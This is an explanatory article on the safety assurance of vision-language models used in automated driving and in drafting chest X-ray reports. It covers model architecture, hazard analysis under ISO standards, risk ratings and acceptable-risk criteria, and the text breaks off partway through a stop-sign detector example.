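# Safety assurance of vision-language models in automated driving and medical imaging

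## Vision-language models in safety-critical use

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Chatbots that answer questions about photographs are a familiar example. VLMs are a kind of foundation model, which developers train on large volumes of data and then adapt to particular tasks (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, 2026). Car makers now build VLMs into vehicles, and medical software companies build them into products that draft radiology reports. A wrong output in either setting can injure someone. Anyone who relies on these products, or permits others to, needs assurance, which is justified confidence, based on grounds that others can inspect, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

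Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. A van is parked just short of the crossing, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The front camera captures only her head and one shoulder. A driving model has to use those images to plan the car's path for the next few seconds, and the correct plan is to slow down.

In a medical imaging example, a patient with sudden chest pain has a chest X-ray in an emergency department. The image shows a pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. A small pneumothorax may appear only as a thin line near the edge of the chest, with no lung markings beyond it. A VLM drafts the report, and a radiologist then reads, corrects and signs it.

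Vision-language models in driving and medical imaging can fail by omission, leaving out something important in the image. A car may keep its speed because the model missed a pedestrian, or a draft radiology report may read "no pneumothorax" when the scan shows one. The models can also fail by fabrication, often called hallucination, adding something that is not there. A car may then brake hard for a nonexistent pedestrian with another car close behind, or a healthy patient may get a chest drain.

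### From image to text

A standard VLM consists mainly of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch's content. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders.

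*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives image sizes for a driving model. A camera image of 448 by 280 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, makes a grid of 32 by 20. The model then halves the grid in each direction, which leaves 160 vectors, each representing a block of roughly 28 by 28 pixels. If the visible part of a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 40 high, she takes up a handful of these blocks at most. The encoder mixes information between patches, so each vector can also contain information from outside its block, but the pedestrian is still a small part of the input.

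Automated vehicles often carry six to ten cameras, and encoding every image this way would still produce thousands of vectors at each time step, too many for real-time driving. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore also supports an encoder that merges the images from all the cameras into 288 vectors per time step, or about 41 per image with seven cameras, and reports no major loss on driving metrics. This result is reassuring about driving in general but is weaker evidence about the crossing, because an average over many scenes can stay the same while a rare, half-hidden pedestrian becomes harder to detect.

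The next component, the projector, lets the language model process the image vectors as input tokens alongside the prompt. Text tokens are words or fragments of words, and the model represents each as a vector. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating chest X-ray reports, describes the projector as a learned adapter, typically a small neural network, that converts the image vectors into the same space as the text tokens.

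From there the model writes one token at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, starts from the usual formula for a language model and lets each probability depend on the visual tokens as well:

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v)$$

Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens and $t_i$ for the $i$-th text token. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one and appends it to the text.

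Each new token thus depends on the image and on the text so far, and training, not the formula, determines how much weight each gets. Page (2026), in *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, describes how report-writing models come to rely more on their own earlier output as the report grows. Once a draft mentions an enlarged heart, for example, the model may add fluid in the lungs even if the X-ray shows none, because the two often occur together in heart failure. For the patient with the pneumothorax, the model is probably biased toward denying a finding that is present, because radiologists write "no pneumothorax" in so many routine reports that the phrase is a likely continuation whatever the image contains.

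### From text to a driving path

*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a VLM followed by an action decoder. Text alone cannot steer a car, so the decoder produces an action, usually a planned path. A current example is Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released with open weights in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with 32 billion in a VLM called the Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner and about 2 billion in a component called the action expert.

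NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super takes in video from up to seven cameras, text such as a navigation instruction, and a record of the car's recent motion. According to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026), it outputs a path of 64 points at intervals of a tenth of a second, covering the next 6.4 seconds. It also produces a reasoning trace, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. This is a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is emerging from behind the van".

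*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes how the VLM and the action expert connect in Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier and smaller version. The VLM processes the images, motion history and prompt, then writes the trace token by token. Throughout, each VLM layer keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for every token. Each layer of the action expert reads the cache of the matching VLM layer. NVIDIA describes the same hand-over in Alpamayo 2 Super more generally, saying that the action expert converts the reasoner's internal representation into a path.

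The expert starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions in a fixed number of steps, ten in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. The training method, flow matching, is fairly simple to state. Take a recorded driving action $a$, some random noise $\epsilon$ and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix them:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

The expert learns to predict $a - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. In use, no recorded action is available, so the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predictions.

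An action here is a pair of values, acceleration and curvature, for each tenth of a second. NVIDIA had practical reasons for this choice. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that sensor noise disturbed training on raw positions, and that writing positions out as text tokens is slow and ignores the physical limits on how a car can move. Equations of motion convert the actions into a path. Speed, for instance, follows

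$$v_{i+1} = v_i + 0.1\,a_i$$

so a car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared is down to 9.7 after the first step. If it keeps braking at that rate, it stops in about 17 metres.

The cache covers the images, the motion history and the prompt as well as the trace, so the trace is only one of several influences on the path. Kim and colleagues also found that, in the VLM's later layers, the units most important for writing the trace often differ from those most important for the path. A trace that mentions the pedestrian therefore does not guarantee a path that slows for her.

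### Four roles

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include collision avoidance in cars and diagnostic assistance in hospitals. Whether a model is safety-critical depends on how it is used. A developer can use the same Alpamayo 2 Super weights to sort old video or to plan a moving car's path, but only the second use puts anyone at immediate risk. The roles below differ in how directly an error can harm a person.

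A model's errors affect driving most directly when the model itself makes the driving decisions. XPeng, a Chinese car maker, began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA to its cars on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). The system converts camera images directly into driving decisions, and XPeng sells it as level 2 assistance, as MotorBox reports in *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina*. At level 2, the human driver must supervise at all times. An alarm sounds after 25 seconds with hands off the wheel, according to Il Messaggero's *XPeng, la futura P7 a guida autonoma*. Supervision may not prevent a collision, because if the model misses a pedestrian, the driver has to notice and brake in the time that remains. At 36 km/h, the car travels 10 metres during each second of delay. XPeng plans the commercial debut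 of its robotaxi for 2027, according to Il Messaggero's *Xpeng presenta l'architettura Turing Physical AI e svela il robot umanoide IRON*.

Waymo already runs robotaxis with no driver, but gives its VLM a limited role. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM" for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A second encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another component uses the output of both to generate the car's path. A separate validation layer in the car then checks the path. Waymo trains the smaller models used in the car from larger ones with a similar structure, but does not specify whether the smaller models include a VLM. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to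 self-driving* (2026) reports that the company has driven 200 million driverless miles, which gives his opinion some weight, but also that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo.

In the advising role, a human reviews the model's output before it affects the patient. The medical AI company Aidoc (2026) has developed First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text for a clinician's final approval. In June the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted First Read a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed a device's path to market but does not permit its sale. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reports the same status for a second drafting product. Software with the smaller task of marking suspicious regions has got further. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports FDA clearance for a product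 that detects and locates pneumothorax and other abnormalities. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judge that VLM applications are not yet widely used in healthcare. They note that the impressive results come mostly from retrospective studies, often small, and that performance may well drop in prospective trials.

A model that monitors another system does harm mainly when something else also fails. In *LLMs Take the Wheel*, the self-driving truck company Kodiak describes such a use. Its truck repeatedly compares camera images with phrases such as "emergency vehicles" or "person close to the camera", the second of which is meant to catch someone blocking the lens. The VLM scores how well an image matches a phrase and does not need to write any text. If it misses a blocked camera, the truck's other sensors may still detect what lies ahead. A false alarm might cause a needless stop, which can be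 dangerous on a motorway. Kodiak presents the VLM as part of its driving system but gives no error rates and does not state whether trucks in paid service use it, so this is best read as a company's account of its development work. The equivalent in radiology would be a second reader that flags discrepancies, which Page reports that the Buffalo researchers behind *CWCD* propose as a future use.

Vision-language models are furthest from the road when they are used offline. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super on a data-centre processor, where it used about 70 gigabytes of memory. The company's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends the model mostly for development, where it can teach smaller models that fit in a car, label recorded scenes and evaluate the smaller models' output. It is available for these uses, and in none of them does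 it drive passengers. Its errors can still reach the road later, and in large numbers, through the smaller models. If the large model regularly fails to label pedestrians behind parked vans, a small model trained on those labels may also fail to detect them, and the test may miss the problem if the large model evaluates the small one. Waymo's driving, simulation and evaluation models all derive from one foundation model, which the company presents as a strength because improvements carry over, but blind spots could carry over too.

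### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety has a narrower meaning in engineering than in everyday speech. The National Academies define harm as injury to people or damage to their health, property or the environment, and safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context. A system is safe when its risk is below that level, so safety is a matter of degree and depends on context.

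Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so every error counts equally. Suppose one model drafts 100 radiology reports and its only error is a missed pneumothorax, while another misdates an old, healed rib fracture in five of its 100 reports. The second model is very likely safer, even though it is less accurate.

Reliability means that a system keeps performing its specified function without breaking down. A reliable system can still be unsafe. For example, a driving model that has never learned to slow for half-hidden pedestrians can run for years without a fault and drive past them at full speed every time.

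Security is protection against deliberate interference. An intruder who copies a hospital's X-rays breaches security but doesn't change any patient's treatment. If the intruder swaps two patients' images, the breach also becomes a safety problem, because a draft report that matches the image may describe the wrong patient's lungs.

Engineers in many industries make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Each claim in it is a statement that could turn out false, such as "on city streets at up to 50 km/h, the car yields to pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles at crossings". Evidence, such as the results of several thousand simulated approaches, supports the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and its weaknesses are easy to overlook. For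 example, if every simulated pedestrian comes into full view three seconds before the car arrives, the results may be correct but support only a claim about pedestrians in plain sight.

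## Hazards and intended function

A safety case can address a hazard, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, only if someone has identified it. Engineers do this through hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could injure people and judge how serious and how likely each one is. Much of this work follows standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For vehicle parts that fail, car makers use ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). For dangerous behavior that occurs when nothing has failed, they use ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019).

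### The terms at the crossing

Harm is an injury, such as the pedestrian's broken leg, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. For vehicles, ISO (2022) defines a hazard by the behaviour of the whole car. At the crossing, the hazard is that the car keeps going at 36 km/h towards a person who is stepping out. A wrong value inside the model is only a possible cause of that hazard.

A fault is an abnormal condition in some part of the system. A camera cable may work loose, or a programming mistake may discard every third image. Once a technician has repaired the fault, the car works as designed again.

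A functional insufficiency is a limit in what the developers specified or in what the system can do, and a car with no faults can have one. For example, a partly hidden pedestrian may be standing on the pavement, about to step into the road. The specification is insufficient if it requires the car to slow only for pedestrians already on the road. Performance is insufficient if the specification covers her but the model, trained on few partly hidden people, does not detect her.

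A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, in this case the parked van. The same model might detect her reliably on an empty street, and a better model might detect her behind the van.

A hazard analysis has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend. Direct misuse can itself trigger the dangerous behaviour, for instance when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and it does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse removes a protection without changing the car's behaviour, for instance when a supervising driver is looking at his phone and does not brake for a pedestrian the model has missed.

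In an ISO 21448 example, a camera that monitors the driver for inattention has an insufficiency of its own. At the crossing, this camera might fail when low sun reflects off the driver's glasses, so the pedestrian gets hurt only if the van, the phone and the low sun coincide.

### Why a model that works as built can be dangerous

The hazard analysis part of ISO 26262 excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace this limit to the standard's definitions. In ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, which is a failure or a departure from the design intent. The approach therefore assumes that a car built exactly as designed is safe. If the model misses a pedestrian while the cameras work, the chips calculate correctly and the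 weights are those the developers approved, an engineer who looks for a fault will find none.

Missing a pedestrian could be considered a departure from the developers' intent, because they intended the car to stop for pedestrians. ISO 21448 accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which are faults built into a design. However, functional insufficiencies and hardware faults need different remedies. A common protection against hardware faults is to run two computers and compare their results. If both run the same model on the same images, both miss the same pedestrian, and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

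Real incidents can be hard to classify. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its tracking system followed the front half of the bus and ignored the rear half, which the car had detected. Engineers could disagree about whether this was a software fault or a specification that did not account for articulated buses.

ISO 21448 closes the gap largely by replacing "malfunctioning" behaviour with "hazardous" behaviour in its definition of a hazard, so driving at a pedestrian counts even if every part works. The standard also explicitly covers functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on failure analysis for AI in driving, ISO 26262 does not cover these sufficiently. ISO has since added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles.

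Engineers can sort possible causes between the two standards, and a large share may involve no fault. A German analysis, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), started with 103 scenarios that could cause a hazard and kept 55 as relevant to ISO 21448, removing mainly faults in control units and communication networks. This analysis covered only one application, so the proportion may not carry over to other vehicles.

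### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) describes the aim as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The crossing could supply an example of each area:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
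|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the pedestrian is in full view, and the car reliably slows. | Area 4: the pedestrian wears a carnival costume that nobody tested, and the car slows anyway. |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a van hides all but her head and shoulder, and tests show that the model often misses her. | Area 3: the van has a life-size photograph of people on its side, and the model treats her as part of it. |

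In area 2, developers can measure the risk and reduce it, for example by training the model on more examples of half-hidden people or making the car slow down near parked vans. In area 3, they cannot write tests for specific scenarios because nobody has thought of them yet. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 instead requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

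The paper also points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. If a car meets each of 100 scenarios once in a century, eliminating them all removes about one dangerous encounter per car per year. Eliminating a single scenario that the car meets every month removes 12.

### Rating the hazard at the crossing

Under ISO 26262, an analyst rates each combination of a hazard and a driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, from E0 to E4. E4 means the situation arises on almost every drive. Controllability is how well the driver or others can avoid the harm, from C0 to C3. C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or others involved could usually avoid it.

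A fault could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian at a crossing. A car at 36 km/h can kill her, so severity is S3. A car in city traffic passes crossings on almost every drive, so exposure is E4. If she steps out 15 metres ahead and the supervising driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing and press the brake, the car covers the whole 15 metres and hits her at full speed. A driver who reacts in one second has 5 metres left, but even hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes about 6. Most drivers would hit her, so controllability is C3.

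The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. If no rating is zero, the analyst can add the numbers: 10 (S3, E4 and C3) gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

The result depends partly on how the analyst describes the situation. If the analyst counts only crossings where a van hides someone about to step out, which a driver may meet once a month, exposure falls to E3 and the level to ASIL C, even though the street is no safer. Driverless cars raise another difficulty because they have no driver whose reactions an analyst could rate. Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for such vehicles. Always rating it C3 is cautious, but then the controllability scale no longer helps to rank hazards.

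ASIL D determines how strictly the car maker must prevent and control faults in the parts involved, but not how often the model must detect a pedestrian half-hidden by the van. Every component could meet ASIL D while the model misses one such pedestrian in ten. The analyst therefore has to continue under ISO 21448, identify the van as a triggering condition and set a criterion for the remaining risk.

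Safeguards also need a hazard analysis. Stopping the car whenever the model is uncertain would protect a pedestrian but might block an ambulance. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. None definitively caused an injury, but they delayed and distracted the crews.

### From a wrong sentence to a harmed patient

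Where the law treats report-drafting software as a medical device, its maker can follow ISO 14971. The standard adds the concept of a hazardous situation, a circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard.

*Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute, notes that ISO 14971 lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards and that this often causes confusion. Incorrect information cannot injure anyone directly, and the institute treats it as a link in a chain of causes. For the patient with chest pain, the chain might begin when the model writes "no pneumothorax". The radiologist signs the draft, and the emergency doctor relies on it and sends the patient home. On this reading, the hazard is the untreated pneumothorax, and the hazardous situation begins when the patient leaves without treatment.

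*Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) gives the two probabilities that analysts use. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Some invented figures show how they work. A hospital takes 10,000 emergency chest X-rays a year, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The model denies it in ten drafts. The radiologist corrects eight of them and signs two, and one of those two patients goes home. P1 is then 1 in 10,000. If one in 20 such patients suffers serious harm, P2 is 0.05, and

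$$P_1 \times P_2 = 0.0001 \times 0.05 = 0.000005$$

This is five cases per million X-rays, or one patient every 20 years at this hospital. If 1,000 similar hospitals use the software, it is 50 patients a year.

Severity is high because air that keeps leaking into the chest can compress the heart and the other lung and kill the patient. According to *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, manufacturers can sort severity and likelihood into levels if they lack exact numbers. The paper describes risk in ISO 14971 as likelihood multiplied by severity, but the standard defines it only as a "combination" of the two. A manufacturer using the standard's definition can therefore treat a rare death as worse than many bruises, even if multiplication would give both the same score.

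P1 also depends on how people use the drafts. If the radiologist comes to trust them and corrects only five of the ten errors, P1 rises to 2.5 in 10,000, even though the model has not changed. Signing drafts unread is a foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971, which defines the term to include any unintended use that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

Medical devices show the same contrast between broken parts and working models as cars do. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* scores a clinical AI workflow by failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies ratings of how often something goes wrong, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. A hardware failure that produces a faulty output scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, mainly because its errors are hard to detect. The ratings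 are estimates, but they make sense for report drafting, where a report with a wrong finding can look just like a correct one.

Makers of VLM products have less guidance than makers of other machine-learning devices. ISO (2026) published guidance in June 2026 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but the guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A VLM that drafts reports uses both. The general ISO 14971 process still applies to it, but its maker has to identify the hazards of generated text without that guidance.

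### Errors in generated text

One way to find those hazards is to classify errors by what a reader might do as a result:

| Error | In the draft report | Possible consequence | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft does not mention the pneumothorax. | The patient goes home untreated. | The trace mentions the van but not the pedestrian. |
| Fabrication | The draft reports a pneumothorax in a healthy patient. | The patient gets a needless chest drain. | The trace mentions a pedestrian who does not exist. |
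| Wrong side or location | The pneumothorax is on the right, but the draft puts it on the left. | A doctor puts the drain into the healthy side. | The trace puts the pedestrian on the far pavement. |
| Wrong relation | The draft places the tip of a drain inside the air pocket, but it lies outside. | Staff rely on a drain that does not work. | The trace describes her as waiting for the car, but she is stepping out. |
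| Wrong negation | The draft reads "no pneumothorax", but there is one. | The doctor stops looking for one. | The trace reads "no pedestrians". |
| Unjustified certainty | The draft rules out a pneumothorax on a blurred image. | The doctor cancels a scan that would have settled the question. | The trace reads "the crossing is clear", but the van hides half of it. |

The categories can overlap. If a patient has a pneumothorax, a report that says "No pneumothorax" both omits the finding and denies it. The denial is probably more dangerous than silence because it gives the doctor an apparent answer, whereas a doctor who finds no mention of a pneumothorax may check the image.

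In driving, the consequences of an error also depend on how the vehicle uses the model's text. Some systems produce a decision in words, such as "yield", which a separate planner carries out. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision and Language* that the translation from such words into exact limits on motion is often underspecified. An ambiguous or wrong word can therefore affect the car's path in ways that are hard to predict.

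A radiology report can be almost entirely correct and still be dangerous. Suppose a 60-word draft describes the heart, bones and lungs correctly and gives the correct size for the pneumothorax, but has "left" instead of "right". It matches a correct report in 59 of 60 words, or 98%. Another draft might differ from the correct report in 20 words and still describe every finding correctly. A score based on matching words would favour the first draft, even though it could lead a clinician to put a drain in the healthy side of the chest.

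### The specification argument

A critic of VLMs in safety-critical systems could argue as follows:

1. To verify a system is to check it against a specification.
2. Nobody can fully specify the correct output for open-ended images and text.
3. Therefore, verification of a VLM is incomplete.

The first premise is sound, but a partial specification still allows a partial check. The huge number of possible images is not enough to establish the second premise. A pocket calculator accepts more sums than anyone could list, yet the rules of arithmetic specify every answer. Developers have no such rules for recognising a pedestrian, so they use training examples instead. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. Free text makes specification harder still, because two radiologists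 can correctly describe the same X-ray in quite different words.

Burton proposes that developers specify limits on the system's behaviour in place of every correct output. They write a contract that consists of assumptions $A$ and guarantees $G$:

$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input $i$ that meets the assumptions, the system's output $M(i)$ must meet the guarantees. A requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Developers have to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many images in a row the system may miss them. The car at the crossing needs about 17 metres to stop under gentle braking. If the system may miss the pedestrian for half a second, the car can travel another 5 metres before braking, so the guarantee has to apply from at least 22 metres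 away.

Because nobody can test every input, Burton requires the guarantees to hold only for a large enough share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often each occurs in use. Those frequencies are never known exactly, and they strongly affect the failure rate. Suppose a model misses half of all half-hidden pedestrians and makes no other errors. If such pedestrians appear in 1% of test approaches, the model fails in 0.5% of all test approaches. On a street full of delivery vans, where they appear in 10% of approaches, it fails in 5%.

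Burton's causal model traces how a failure develops from its cause. At the crossing, the cause could be a training set with too few half-hidden people. This leaves the car's model poor at detecting them, which is the insufficiency. The van creates an input that triggers the insufficiency, and the model misses the pedestrian, which is the error. The error becomes a failure if no later component corrects it and the car keeps its speed.

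Developers can act on each link in this chain. They can add training images, test the model on half-hidden people, and compare its output with radar. They can also measure how well each step works, for example by calculating the share of missed pedestrians that the radar comparison catches. Burton cautions that missed objects may be harder to catch than false detections, and more critical.

Under the causal model, the conclusion of the specification argument still holds but is less damaging. Developers can verify many separate properties, but they still have to infer the safety of the whole system from them. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith", which good evidence should make as small as possible.

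A VLM needs more guarantees than the pedestrian detector in Burton's example. A developer can guarantee that a draft radiology report will include every pneumothorax above a certain size and place it on the correct side. But the draft will also contain sentences about the heart, the bones and much else, and each sentence needs its own guarantee.

No product has to handle every possible image. A driving function has an operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include places, times, weather and the car's speed. A medical device has an intended use, which typically covers the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users and the setting. Burton expects that many applications will need a narrower scope before anyone can make a convincing safety argument.

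Narrowing the intended function is most effective as a safety argument when it limits the system's output as well as its input. Software that only marks a possible pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of standing adults has a testable specification, because experts can usually agree on whether an image shows one. A model that drafts reports on the same X-rays can still write any sentence about them. In driving, an operational design domain limited to dry city streets in daylight still includes vans with photographs on their sides, and a model could mistake the pictured objects for real ones.

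Someone or something must also keep the system within its limits. Koopman and Widen observe that earlier safety practice often left this to human operators, such as pilots who avoid extreme weather. A driverless car must recognise such conditions itself, avoid setting off in them, and respond safely if they arise on the way. Recognising conditions such as fog is another perception task that can fail. In a hospital, a child's X-ray may reach a model intended for adult X-rays unless software or staff stop it.

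Developers can also restrict how the car drives, which may help more than restricting where it drives. Burton's example is a lower speed in certain weather, and the same approach works near parked vans. At 20 km/h, the car stops in about 5 metres under the same gentle braking. The model can then detect the pedestrian later, when she takes up more of the image, and the car can still stop in time. The drawback is a slower journey on every street with parked vans.

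## Acceptable risk in automated driving

No matter how much developers improve a driving model, some risk remains that the car will hit a pedestrian at a crossing. Regulators and standards bodies have several ways of deciding whether that risk is low enough for public roads, and the same car can pass under one and fail under another.

### Standards of acceptable risk

The basic standard in vehicle safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles similarly require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. The ISO definition sets no numerical threshold, so whoever applies it has to weigh how severe the injury would be, who bears the risk and how easily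 the manufacturer could reduce it.

No vehicle can meet the stricter standard of zero risk. If a pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of a car travelling at 36 km/h, no brakes can stop it in time. A draft of the UN's global regulation came close to this standard with a clause that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that an absolute ban does not account for stopping distances, blocked sensors and unpredictable road users. Whether the clause amounts to an absolute ban depends on the meaning of "cause", since a car arguably does not cause a collision with someone who jumps in front of it.

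Another standard requires the car to crash less often than human drivers do on average. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could pass while driving worse than a sober, attentive person.

The UN rules instead compare the car with "a competent and careful human driver". This driver has no published crash rate, so manufacturers have to define the driver themselves. Draft guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers compare the car with a reference driver, check its behaviour directly, or combine approaches. It does not favour any approach.

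The choice of reference driver can decide the result. Some models assume a driver who does nothing until danger is apparent and then brakes fully. Suppose the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, and this driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 36 km/h, the driver needs almost 14 metres to stop and so hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. An automated car that does the same has matched the reference driver. But a careful driver would have noticed the van, slowed to 20 km/h beforehand, and stopped within about 6 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

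### Fewer crashes overall, more at crossings

Some invented figures show how the standards can disagree. They give injury crashes per 100 million kilometres in one city:

| | Average drivers | Careful drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| All other situations | 90 | 68 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The automated car fails the zero-risk standard, as every car does. It easily passes the average-driver standard, with 40 fewer crashes. It also has fewer crashes in total than careful drivers, because it never looks at a phone or falls asleep. But it injures people at parked vans 15 times as often as careful drivers do. Whether it meets the careful-driver standard therefore depends on whether the authority compares total crashes or individual situations.

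The argument for allowing the car is that a ban would lead to 40 more injury crashes per 100 million kilometres if its passengers went back to driving themselves. This argument is strong if the only choices are to allow the car as it is or to ban it, but much weaker if the manufacturer can make the car slow down near parked vans, which would delay passengers by a few seconds on each street. A risk that the manufacturer knows about and could reduce with so little delay is hard to call reasonable, and the pedestrians who bear it may never ride in the car.

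The total also depends on how often the car meets hidden pedestrians, so a manufacturer needs evidence for particular situations as well.

### ISO/PAS 8800

For AI components, car makers can use ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision. It adapts ISO 26262 to faults in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It does not cover hazard analysis, so the car maker has to supply the results of an analysis of the whole vehicle.

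From those results, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system and identify the properties it needs, such as robustness, the ability to keep working when rain or glare changes the image. They choose an architecture that limits the effect of errors, for instance by adding a second source of information. They analyse the training data for gaps, test the AI component both alone and within the larger system, and plan how to collect data from cars on the road and respond to new risks. An assurance argument connects this work to the claim that the AI system's risk is not unreasonable, and developers re-evaluate the argument periodically while the cars are in use.

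ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a minimum detection rate or a maximum crash rate. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Each project therefore has to make its own safety argument, so two car makers can follow the specification and produce very different evidence.

### A stop-sign detector, step by step

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a component that detects road signs. The example covers functional insufficiencies but not hardware faults.

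Engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle as a whole may miss per 1,000 miles, then use the number of signs it is likely to pass to calculate an acceptable probability of missing each one. The vehicle's camera takes many images, or frames, as it approaches a sign, so it has several chances to detect it. Taking this into account, along with speed and braking, the engineers require the component to detect stop signs in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres on the vehicle's path. They also limit false detections and require the detected position to be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

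If errors in different frames were independent, a component that detects signs in 95% of frames would miss a sign in five consecutive frames about once in three million times. But errors often share a cause, such as a branch in front of the sign. If the engineers count frames from all signs together, a component could reach 95% by detecting 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. The requirement would then permit the kind of failure that the vehicle analysis was supposed to limit.

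Developers cannot train a model directly on metres and missed signs per mile, so they translate the requirements into a machine-learning measure. Hawkins uses mean average precision, which combines how many of the signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The model draws a box around each sign, and developers compare it with a box drawn by a person:

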